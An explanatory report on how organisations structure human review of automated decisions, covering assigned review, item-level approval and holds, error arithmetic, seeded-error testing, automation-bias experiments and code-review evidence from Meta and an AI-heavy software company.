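# Assigned Review, Item-Level Approval and Holds in High-Stakes Automated Decisions

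## What the three patterns are and how error catching is measured

Software now decides, or comes close to deciding, whether someone receives a welfare benefit, an insurer pays for a treatment or a bank sends a payment. Organisations that use software this way often require a person to examine the results, which researchers and regulators call human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Many organisations ask for per-item accountability, which is narrower and easier to inspect. It requires that, for each output (a single result, such as one denial, test result, payment or command), one identifiable person can explain its release and answer for it. Per-item accountability concerns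 duties and records, and an organisation can have it in full while most of its errors go uncaught.

Organisations set up human review of automated decisions by assigned review, by item-level approval, or by a hold with named release. Each pattern assigns a named person, the reviewer, to an output, which is probably why people confuse them, and one system can use all three. They differ in what the reviewer has to do and in whether anything waits until she has done it.

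### One claim, three arrangements

An agency that pays unemployment benefit might use software that compares each claim with employers' payroll records and grants or refuses it. A woman who has lost a warehouse job claims for the second week of March. The software refuses her claim because the payroll record shows a payment from her old employer that week. The refusal is wrong because the payment was for work she did in February. A caseworker who opens the payroll record can see the dates of the work, but the one-line summary on the caseworker's screen gives only the date of payment.

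Under assigned review, the refusal goes to one caseworker. The agency needs a routing rule to decide which outputs go to review, to which reviewer, and to how many. Without assignment, the refusal would sit in a shared queue, where any of thirty people might take it, or no one might. The assigned caseworker sees the claim, the software's reason and, if she opens it, the payroll record. Assignment does not determine when the refusal takes effect, so the letter may go out tonight with the review due by Friday. The agency's files show who was assigned to review the refusal, but not necessarily whether she did.

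Item-level approval also requires the caseworker to enter yes or no on each claim, and the agency stores her answer with her name and the time. Approving a batch of 200 refusals, a sample, or the software as a whole does not count. If the program that sends the letters doesn't check for an approval, it will still send refusals that nobody has answered.

A hold closes that gap because the refusal cannot take effect until a condition is met. With named release, an authorised caseworker must lift the hold under her own name. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) set out what this requires for AI agents whose actions nobody can undo. In their design, only one component holds the credential for the action, and it acts only after checking a stored approval. That approval contains the evidence shown to the reviewer, her identity and credentials, the version of the policy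 in force, and the times. They argue that a log entry reading "Alice approved" would not be enough, because it does not identify what she approved or under which policy. In the benefit agency, the program that sends the letters would check that a caseworker released this refusal, on this payroll data, under the current rules. If someone changed the decision after her release, the release would no longer count.

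Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the scheme on 271,035 traces of past code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. The test suggests that the record-keeping is feasible, but it doesn't show whether reviewers catch more errors under the scheme. A caseworker can satisfy every condition of the hold by reading the summary line and clicking "release" without ever opening the payroll record.

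Some similar arrangements do less for the individual claim. An auditor who reviews a sample of last month's decisions leaves most claims unreviewed. A supervisor who watches the daily refusal rate and can stop the software may notice that refusals have doubled, but will not notice one woman's February wages. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes a reviewer in the path of each output ("in the loop") from a supervisor of aggregate behaviour ("on the loop"). With appeal, review begins only after the refusal has taken effect, and only if the claimant objects.

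Timing matters most here. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on real-time review in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) because a person can then still step in before the output takes effect. A hold guarantees time to step in, but assigned review may not. Organisations also tend to move away from real-time review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an article on AI in software security, describes people moving from approving each action, to monitoring a stream of actions, to reading a summary afterwards. This happens partly because people become complacent and partly because a human approval step slows down a fast machine until somebody removes it.

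### Answering for a decision and taking the blame

The caseworker can be "accountable" in two senses, and in practice one may apply without the other. The first is that a claimant, a manager or a judge can ask her why she released the refusal, and she can explain. The second is that she is punished if the refusal turns out to be wrong.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how American law treats people placed inside automated decisions, distinguish correcting errors from being accountable. They accept that a person may fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. For a person who lacks these, they borrow two terms from the researcher M. C. Elish. A "liability sponge" (coined with Tim Hwang) takes on legal and moral liability for an outcome she could not affect. A "moral crumple zone" does the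 same, but also shields the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result, but a reviewer without that power can still take the blame.

Advisers in Poland's public employment service had formal authority over decisions but often little real authority. Between 2014 and 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the right to override it. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override it, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Although each job seeker's category had an identifiable adviser responsible for it, it would be hard to say that the adviser had decided it.

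Some people hope that accountability, in the sense of having to answer for a decision, will itself catch errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people decide differently when they expect to have to justify their decision, a claim that experiments can test. But blame may have the opposite effect. The EDPS points out that reviewers sometimes leave an output unchanged because they fear the consequences of overriding it if the machine turns out to have been right. Its later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore asks for an analysis of root causes after a failure rather than a search for a scapegoat.

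### The arithmetic of remaining errors

Whether errors get through is a matter of counting:

**Remaining errors = all errors × (1 − share of errors routed to a reviewer × catch rate) + wrong overrides**

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects, counting only those that reach her. A wrong override occurs when she changes or rejects a correct output, which adds an error the software had not made.

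Suppose the benefit agency's software produces 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. A hold stops 1,000 that look risky, including 120 of the wrong ones, so the share routed is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Reviewers spend six minutes on each held claim, catch half of the 120 wrong decisions and wrongly override 1% of the 880 correct ones. This leaves 200 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) + 8.8, or about 149 errors.

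Having a person review every claim would cover the 80 wrong decisions that no reviewer saw, but it could leave more errors than no review if the total review time stays the same. At six minutes each, 1,000 claims take 100 hours. Spread over 10,000 claims, those 100 hours give 36 seconds each. If the catch rate then falls to 20% and the rate of wrong overrides stays at 1%, reviewers catch 40 errors and create 98. About 258 errors remain, compared with 200 without review.

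| Arrangement | Wrong outputs reaching a reviewer | Caught | Wrong overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Hold on 1,000 risky outputs, six minutes each | 120 | 60 | 9 | 149 |
| Hold on 1,000 outputs picked at random, six minutes each | 20 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| All 10,000 outputs, 36 seconds each | 200 | 40 | 98 | 258 |

All these rates are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism. Universal review does worse than no review only if hurried reviewers override more than about 0.4% of correct decisions. The hold would do better than universal review even if reviewers never overrode a correct decision, because a 20% catch rate would leave 160 errors, against 149 under the hold.

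The row for random selection shows how much the routing contributes. With the same reviewers, the same six minutes and the same catch rate, almost all of the gain disappears, because only 2% of the claims they see are wrong instead of 12%. Review reduces total errors only when the catch rate divided by the rate of wrong overrides exceeds the number of correct outputs per wrong one among those reviewed. That threshold is about 7 for the risky group and 49 for a random group. Reviewers who catch 50% of wrong outputs and wrongly override 1% of correct ones have a ratio of 50, which barely exceeds the threshold for a random group. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, gives no numbers on reviewers but also says that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach them, and that appointing competent people does not determine which ones do.

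How fast the catch rate falls as checking time shrinks is an empirical question, and 20% for a 36-second check may be too high. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of missing an error decays exponentially with checking time. If a six-minute check finds half of the errors, then by this formula a 36-second check finds only about 7%, and universal review would leave about 285 errors. Real reviewers might do better if many errors are obvious at a glance, though the error in the woman's February wages is not.

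The underlying constraint, according to Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), is that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available hours. Otherwise, some outputs go unreviewed or all of them get a less thorough review. Naito offers this as an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites consistent evidence from patent offices. When promotions cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

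Ample time does not guarantee a good catch rate either, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other available information. A caseworker shows this bias when she accepts "paid in claim week" without opening the payroll record, or when she passes a claim because the software raised no flag. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites earlier research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that the bias affects experts as well as novices and is hard to remove through training or instruction.

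### Why the override rate is not enough

Most organisations that record approvals already know what share of outputs their reviewers approve or override. A 99% approval rate does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, nor does a 7% override rate prove that they are vigilant.

In the worked example, the reviewers of the 1,000 held claims make about 69 overrides, 60 of them right and 9 wrong. Reviewers who overrode 69 held claims at random would correct about 8 wrong decisions and spoil about 61 correct ones. Both groups have an override rate of 6.9%, but the first leaves 149 errors and the second about 252. A 99% approval rate is just as ambiguous, because the software may be very accurate or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without checking them.

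*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight and recommends reading such figures together with reviews of actual cases. A high rate may just mean the software is bad, and the EDPS checklist advises against putting into production any system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat disagreement between the system and the reviewer as a proxy for the outcome of review, not as a measure of correctness. The EDPS checklist rightly lists error detection rate and override frequency as separate indicators. The detection rate is harder to measure because someone has to know which outputs were wrong.

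### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real items to measure whether reviewers notice it. The benefit agency could add invented claims with faulty refusals to its caseworkers' queues, count how many refusals the caseworkers stop, and remove the rest before any letter goes out.

Airports have long done this with threat image projection. The X-ray system inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scans of some real passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the object was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, the bag goes for a further search. The system records each projection as a hit or a miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set minimum.

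In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined how trustworthy these scores are, using 1,199,838 projections seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They define reliability as the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups, took roughly 100 projections per screener. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 projections depending on the half-year. The later periods needed more because average scores had risen closer to the maximum. A caseworker who handles a few dozen held claims a week would need a long time to see that many seeded ones, so an agency can estimate a whole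 team's catch rate far sooner than any one member's.

The same study compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on projections also did better on the real items, but they found only 79% of these, a lower rate than for projected ones. So seeded errors can be used to rank reviewers and track changes over time, but the raw percentage caught probably overstates the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

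Part of the reason is that planted items can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images, and 34% were rated as showing a visible artefact or an implausible scenario. The figure was 65% when the system projected the object onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag. Invented benefit claims written from a template would presumably have the same weakness. Seeding also changes the catch rate, because people are worse at spotting rare targets and planted errors make targets less rare. Airports count this as a benefit, but it means that the measured catch rate describes performance with seeding in place.

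The airport data could not supply a rate of false alarms because the system kept only totals of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of those for reasons such as oversized liquids. This is a serious gap for the remaining-errors formula, since wrong overrides turned universal review into a net loss in the example. An agency that wants to measure both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate has to seed correct decisions along with faulty ones. The EDPS checklist includes regular injections of anomalies, with the accuracy and speed of the response recorded. ICO's *Human review*, from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

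### Blind re-review and appeals

In re-review, which uses real errors, a second person decides a sample of past cases again and the organisation compares the answers. It works best as an independent check, where the second person does not know the first answer. In a primed check, the second person has already seen the first answer, such as "refused" on the file, and may repeat the original mistake. Lijo bases the measurement of escaped errors on an independent, blind audit done after the work is finished.

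The re-review sample has to include released, overridden and unreviewed claims. In the worked example, the automated decision was wrong in 60 of the 931 held claims that reviewers released and in 9 of the 69 they overrode. It was also wrong in 80 of the 9,000 other claims, which no one reviewed. An agency that re-reviews only the released claims will find an error rate of about 6%, but it won't know its catch rate, because the errors that reviewers caught are among the overridden claims. It also won't know how many errors the routing rule missed.

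American unemployment insurance already uses audits of this kind. State agencies draw weekly random samples of both paid and denied claims, and independent investigators audit them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary*. The department's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that the programme reconstructs the claims process for each sampled case from data that trained investigators have verified. Because this goes beyond rereading the file, it would have revealed the February dates. *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' advocacy group, uses the results for denied claims to check states' rates of improper denial. The programme estimates the errors that remain at the end of the process. To calculate a catch rate, an agency must also have kept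 the software's original output and the reviewer's answer.

Re-review can uncover many errors, but its results are easy to misread. Crootof and colleagues report that, in an audit of Michigan's unemployment system, 93% of the fraud findings made with no human involved were wrong, against 44% of those with a human reviewer. The difference suggests that reviewers helped, but it is not their catch rate, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case and a process that is wrong 44% of the time has hardly been checked in the ordinary sense. Re-reviewers also make mistakes, so their verdicts are only a better estimate of the truth.

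Appeals take the least work to collect of any information about errors, because claimants do the detecting, but they are also the most one-sided. People who were paid by mistake have little reason to appeal, and people who were wrongly refused can do so only if they understand the refusal, know the procedure and think it worth the trouble. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not file because they do not know how or fear being put at a disadvantage, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence of a low number of errors. The article suggests reading the filing rate alongside tests of how accessible the procedure is, how long cases take and how often appeals succeed, and checking that someone other than the original decision-maker reviews the case.

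## Experiments on whether accountable people check more

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who studied cockpit automation with NASA, began testing whether people check a machine more carefully when they have to answer for the result. They first measured how many errors people made because they were using an automated aid.

### Errors that come with an automated aid

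*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it, as when she passes a faulty claim that the software did not flag. She makes a commission error when she follows the aid's instruction without verifying it or despite evidence against it, as when she releases the refusal based on February wages.

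Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right, so checking them would have exposed every fault.

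Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Students with the aid therefore caught about 59% of the unannounced events and 35% of the wrong instructions.

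Participants followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced events 81% of the time and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. This makes it doubtful that an agency can get its caseworkers to check more just by warning them that the software makes mistakes.

The aid was still worth having, as the students' average numbers of correct responses show:

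| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figures for the 12 faulty events come from subtracting the first row from the total. The figures for students without the aid look a little too good, since those students could not tell these 12 events from the other 88. The scoring may explain this, because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even a wrong one. If students had kept relying on the aid to the same degree, it could have failed on about 23% of events before they would have done better without it.

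More than half of the errors that remained with the aid came from the 12% of events on which it failed. Human review is supposed to catch these errors. A hold triggered by the software's own flags can address only some of them, because nobody is asked to review an output that the software wrongly left unflagged.

### Accountable for what?

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a similar task with an imperfect aid. They held different groups accountable for overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, how fast they responded, or how well they tracked the target. A comparison group was not accountable for anything.

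Accountability for overall performance or for accuracy reduced both omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or tracking did not. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They attributed commission errors partly to students not taking in the other information and partly to students believing the aid's judgement was better than their own.

This is the best experimental support for the idea that accountability improves checking, but whether students became more careful about the aid depended on what they had to answer for. That condition matters a great deal in an office. A caseworker whose manager asks every Friday how many claims she has cleared is accountable for speed. Although her name appears on every release, she prepares to answer questions about her backlog.

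The experiment also had advantages that most workplaces lack. The students worked for a single session and knew that the people running it cared about the result. A caseworker may release thousands of refusals before anyone asks her about one, and the effect of accountability could fade long before then.

### The pilots

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried a similar manipulation on professionals in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998). Twenty-five airline pilots, all used to highly automated aircraft, flew simulated flights that contained opportunities for omission and commission errors. The researchers made only some of the pilots accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect.

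With 25 pilots, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researcher's announcement may also have done little to make the pilots feel more responsible, because airline pilots are already responsible for the aircraft and its passengers. For students, being answerable for a simulated flight was new. Most reviewers in organisations are like the pilots in that they already have a job, a manager and a professional reputation, so adding a field for their name may not change much.

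The researchers then grouped the pilots by whether they said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation. Those who did were significantly more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This result is only a correlation, although people who favour named sign-off could easily cite it. Pilots brought the feeling of accountability with them or developed it during the flight, whereas the accountability that the researchers assigned at random made no difference.

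A conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check her instruments without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots might also have described themselves as accountable because they remembered checking. Their memories were not very reliable, since pilots explaining their decisions tended to recall signals they had expected but that never appeared. An airline might reasonably use the finding to select or train pilots if it could measure the feeling beforehand, but the finding does not show that an organisation can create the feeling by naming someone as responsible.

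The same research programme also tested whether a second crew member would help, a question that belongs with the evidence on double checks.

### When accountability improves judgement

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed several decades of experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes increases it. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people decide than in what they decide, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

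Each condition rules out an easier way of coping. People who know what the audience thinks can just agree with it. People who learn that they are accountable only after committing to a position tend to look for arguments that they were right. And people judged on results may stick with a bad decision in the hope of rescuing it. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people put less additional money into a failing product when they had to justify how they decided than when they had to answer for the outcome.

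An ordinary sign-off meets these conditions poorly. For example, the caseworker at the benefit agency sees the word "refused" on her screen and has to release the refusal or change it.

The caseworker knows in advance that the agency will store her name, but not which of her decisions anyone will ask about, or whether anyone will ask at all. If a claimant complains in June about a refusal from March, she has already committed herself and will probably defend what she did. She also sees the software's answer before forming her own, so the condition about timing is only half met even when she knows the rules.

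The condition that the audience's views be unknown is usually not met. The agency bought the software, its answer is on the screen, and the reviewer's manager would like a shorter queue. Overriding the software's refusal is also riskier for the reviewer than accepting it, since she can blame the software only if she agreed with it. The Polish advisers whose managers discouraged or forbade overrides knew what those managers wanted.

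The stored approval is also a poor basis for asking the caseworker how she reached her decision, because it doesn't show whether she read the payroll record. Complaints begin with bad outcomes, so a caseworker who checks nothing but happens to be right will rarely have to explain anything.

The agency could come closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions without changing the software. Each week a senior colleague with no stake in the queue could pick a few releases at random, including correct ones, and ask the caseworker what she looked at and why it convinced her. The caseworker would know about these conversations in advance but not which claims would come up. The conversations would not depend on anyone losing a case or filing an appeal. This proposal is an inference from the older experiments, so an agency that adopted it would still need seeded errors or blind re-review to find out whether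 the catch rate had risen.

Lerner and Tetlock also note that accountability helps mainly with errors caused by too little effort or attention. It cannot supply information missing from the reviewer's screen or teach her a rule she never learned. Extra effort can even be harmful. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details than people who did not have to explain themselves. A caseworker who searches every line of a correct refusal for a problem may think she has found one and wrongly override the refusal.

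### Managers and the "AI employee"

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, which varied who had supposedly written the finished documents that managers checked. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources or finance who regularly reviewed job descriptions or budget documents for their job. Of these managers, 23% worked in organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisational charts.

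HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes the version of the study published in July 2026. Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. The drafts were identical except for the stated author. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced them. They told another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee reporting to the manager, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee in the same position. The analysis covered 813 managers.

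Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to how many errors they caught. But managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts caught about 16% fewer errors when the drafts were labelled as coming from an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool", and they asked for additional review 44% more often. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system, according to *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a commentary on a later version of the paper.

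Wiles explains the result by comparing the AI to a spreadsheet. Someone who finds an error in her spreadsheet thinks she made a mistake, but if she starts calling the spreadsheet Steve, she may think Steve made it. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that when something went wrong in one manager's organisation, people asked why their agent, named Kevin, had made a mistake. Delegation alone doesn't explain the pattern, because managers who thought a human employee had written the drafts checked more of the work themselves and asked for less extra review.

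If 23% of the 813 managers came from organisations with AI on their charts, the subgroup had about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each stated author. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), gives a target of about 260 people per author. The design balanced the groups by field, by how often managers reviewed others' work and by whether they used AI daily, but not by whether their organisation had put AI on its chart. Heil notes that this split was not the main one the researchers registered in advance and that some estimates are noisy.

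The researchers still randomised the label within the subgroup, so the comparison between "tool" and "employee" there is a real experiment, though a small one. They did not assign which organisations listed AI agents on their charts. Organisations that do so may also have more reliable AI, busier managers or a habit of passing work along, and any of these could explain why the label had an effect there. As in the study of pilots, the randomised treatment had no significant effect on the whole sample, and the interesting result appeared after the researchers divided people by something they had not controlled. The evidence from the managers is stronger because the label was randomised within the subgroup.

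Much of the public has seen a simpler account of the finding. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm whose researchers co-wrote the paper, says that more than 1,200 managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but omits that the effect was confined to a subgroup. Fortune (2026) likewise says that putting AI agents on organisational charts is making human employees worse at their jobs. HRD opens with a similar generalisation but then explains that the label barely mattered for most managers. Applying the figure to managers in general is a much bigger mistake than the minor discrepancy between 18% in BCG's summary, 16% in the July version and 17% in the later one.

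If the subgroup effect is real, it is large enough to matter. At the benefit agency, a 16% reduction would lower the catch rate for held claims from 50% to 42%, leaving about 158 errors instead of 149.

The additional reviews might make up for this. Wiles and colleagues call the pattern a "hot potato" effect because managers pass the work on before they can be blamed for it. According to Heil, requests for another review rose by 22 percentage points from a baseline of 50%. Suppose the first reviewer catches 50% of errors under the "tool" label and 42% under the "employee" label, and sends on 50% and 72% of the work respectively, regardless of whether errors remain in it. The same number of errors would then get through under both labels if a second reviewer caught about 48% of those left in the work they received. The researchers did not observe any second review, so nobody knows whether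 second reviewers in real organisations catch more or less than that.

Managers also request another review much more often when it is free. Krass reports that 98% of the control group requested one when told it would be free, compared with 45% when told it would be costly. An agency that gives its caseworkers a free button for sending claims to a colleague should expect them to use it a lot, and it will learn very little from the number of clicks about how carefully anyone has read the claims.

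Wiles advises that every AI agent should have a human owner who is responsible if the agent does something wrong. The experiment did not test this advice, though it may well be sensible for other reasons. Managers in all three groups were responsible for the work they reviewed, and the researchers changed how the author was described. To test the advice, they would have to make some managers, but not others, explicitly responsible for the agent's errors and count the errors each group caught.

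### Blame and the incentive to check

Other recent research is more about blame than about checking. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that simply pairing an employee with an AI system can lead other people to hold her mainly responsible, even when this is unwarranted. By contrast, when managers in the subgroup studied by Wiles and colleagues judged themselves, they shifted responsibility towards the AI. A reviewer may therefore feel less responsible for a machine's work while other people hold her more responsible for it. Her organisation would then have someone to blame without having given her a stronger motive to check.

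Many organisations have not settled who that person would be. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders by researchers at the Wharton business school. About a quarter would hold the employee using the AI responsible for a serious error, another quarter the employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% named the vendor, and about as many were unsure. Lerner and Tetlock's first condition is that people know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves. An employee who expects the risk team to answer for an error does not meet this condition, even if her manager later holds her responsible.

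Checking takes effort even when responsibility is clear. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it can become harder and more expensive for an organisation, because failures become rare but remain unpredictable.

A simple calculation based on the benefit agency illustrates the problem. Suppose a six-minute check costs the caseworker effort that she values at $3, and the agency pays her a bonus only when she finds an error. The bonus has to be at least:

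**Cost of one check ÷ (share of outputs that are wrong × catch rate)**

In the earlier example, 12% of the risky claims are wrong and she catches half of those, so a check finds an error 6% of the time and the bonus must be at least $50. If claims are picked at random, only 2% are wrong, so a check finds an error 1% of the time and the bonus must be at least $300. If better software reduced the share of wrong decisions to 0.2%, she would need $3,000 per error. A bonus that large would also tempt her to report errors that weren't there, so someone would have to verify each report.

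The agency could lower the necessary bonus by seeding the queue with deliberate errors. If it added enough faulty refusals to raise the share of wrong claims in a random queue from 2% to 6%, and paid for those catches too, the bonus would fall from $300 to $100. Without seeding, threatening to punish missed errors has the same problem as the bonus, because a caseworker who releases every claim in the random queue unread will be right 98% of the time.

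## Code review at Meta and the effect of naming one reviewer

An organisation can reward, punish or question a reviewer only if it knows who the reviewer is. When items sit in a shared queue, no particular person has to review them, and the organisation may not know who will review an item until somebody picks it up. Software companies have some of the best evidence on the effect of naming one reviewer, because their engineers routinely review each other's work and their tools record the process.

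To change a program, an engineer normally submits a proposed edit, which most companies call a pull request and Meta, the owner of Facebook, calls a diff. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's review process. The engineer writes a summary and a test plan, and the review page highlights every line she added or removed. She chooses at least one reviewer, who can be a person or a team, and the tool notifies them. Reviewers ask questions and request corrections, sometimes over several rounds. Once at least one reviewer accepts the change, it goes through further testing and then into the product.

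This is item-level approval combined with a hold, so a change that nobody looks at just waits.

### Asking a team or asking a person

An author may send her change to a team because she doesn't know who understands the code or doesn't mind who reviews it. Everyone on the team can then reasonably assume that a colleague will review it. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, in which people in a group act late or not at all because each leaves the task to the others.

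In spring 2023, Rigby and colleagues tested a remedy on about 12,500 authors, split at random into two equal groups. In the first group, changes sent only to a team stayed with the team. In the second, software also assigned each of these changes to one person, chosen at random from the three reviewers it ranked as most suitable. Time in review fell by 11.6% in the second group, which would shorten a 24-hour review to about 21 hours. This measure includes waiting and reviewing but not the time authors spend on corrections.

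To check whether the named reviewers were rushing, the researchers also measured how long reviewers spent on each change's review page and found no statistically significant difference. One engineer worried that the new assignments would take time away from other reviews, but changes that already had an individual reviewer did not take significantly longer. Meta then adopted the rule for all changes sent only to a team.

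Rigby and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that naming a reviewer gets a change reviewed sooner, but they did not measure how many defects reviewers caught, so it doesn't show whether the reviews were better. Reading time did not change, which suggests that reviewers didn't rush, but is also slight evidence against the hope that people look harder when a request has their name on it. A reviewer picked at random might catch fewer defects than a volunteer who knew the code, or more than a volunteer who chose the change because it looked easy. Meta could test this by planting errors in changes in both groups.

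Speed can still prevent errors where there is no hold, because a quicker review is more likely to come before the output takes effect.

### Spreading the work

Software that names the most suitable person tends to name the same people again and again. Rigby and colleagues cite research on open-source projects in which 20% of reviewers did about 80% of the reviews. In another randomised test, with about 28,000 authors in winter 2023, they tried to steer changes towards people with more time. The software took each candidate's existing suitability score and reduced it according to how much time she had spent reviewing in the past week:

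**New score = suitability score ÷ e^(0.1 × workload)**

Each extra unit of workload lowered a candidate's score by about 10%. The software reordered only the top five candidates, and the author still chose the reviewer.

When the researchers applied the formula to past reviews, the top-ranked reviewer's workload fell by 73%, but in the live test it fell by only 18%. Authors had passed over people who had time but did not know the code, choosing the top suggestion for 20% of changes instead of 30%. Neither time in review nor reading time changed significantly. Microsoft had earlier reported that reviews became 14% to 21% faster with a similar scheme, while Ericsson found no gain from its own version and decided not to use it.

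The mixed results are not very surprising, since rebalancing redistributes review hours without adding any. It should help very little unless some qualified people are idle.

### When AI doubles the number of changes

Meta ran these tests before AI agents could write whole changes by themselves. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. By the end of the study period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

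The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times, which left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The table combines the growth in volume with the shares that He and colleagues report, counting from 100 pull requests at the start:

| Pull requests | Share at start | Share at end | Number at start | Number at end |
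|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| With a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

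The AI label seems to have mattered less than the volume. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, but they drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion.

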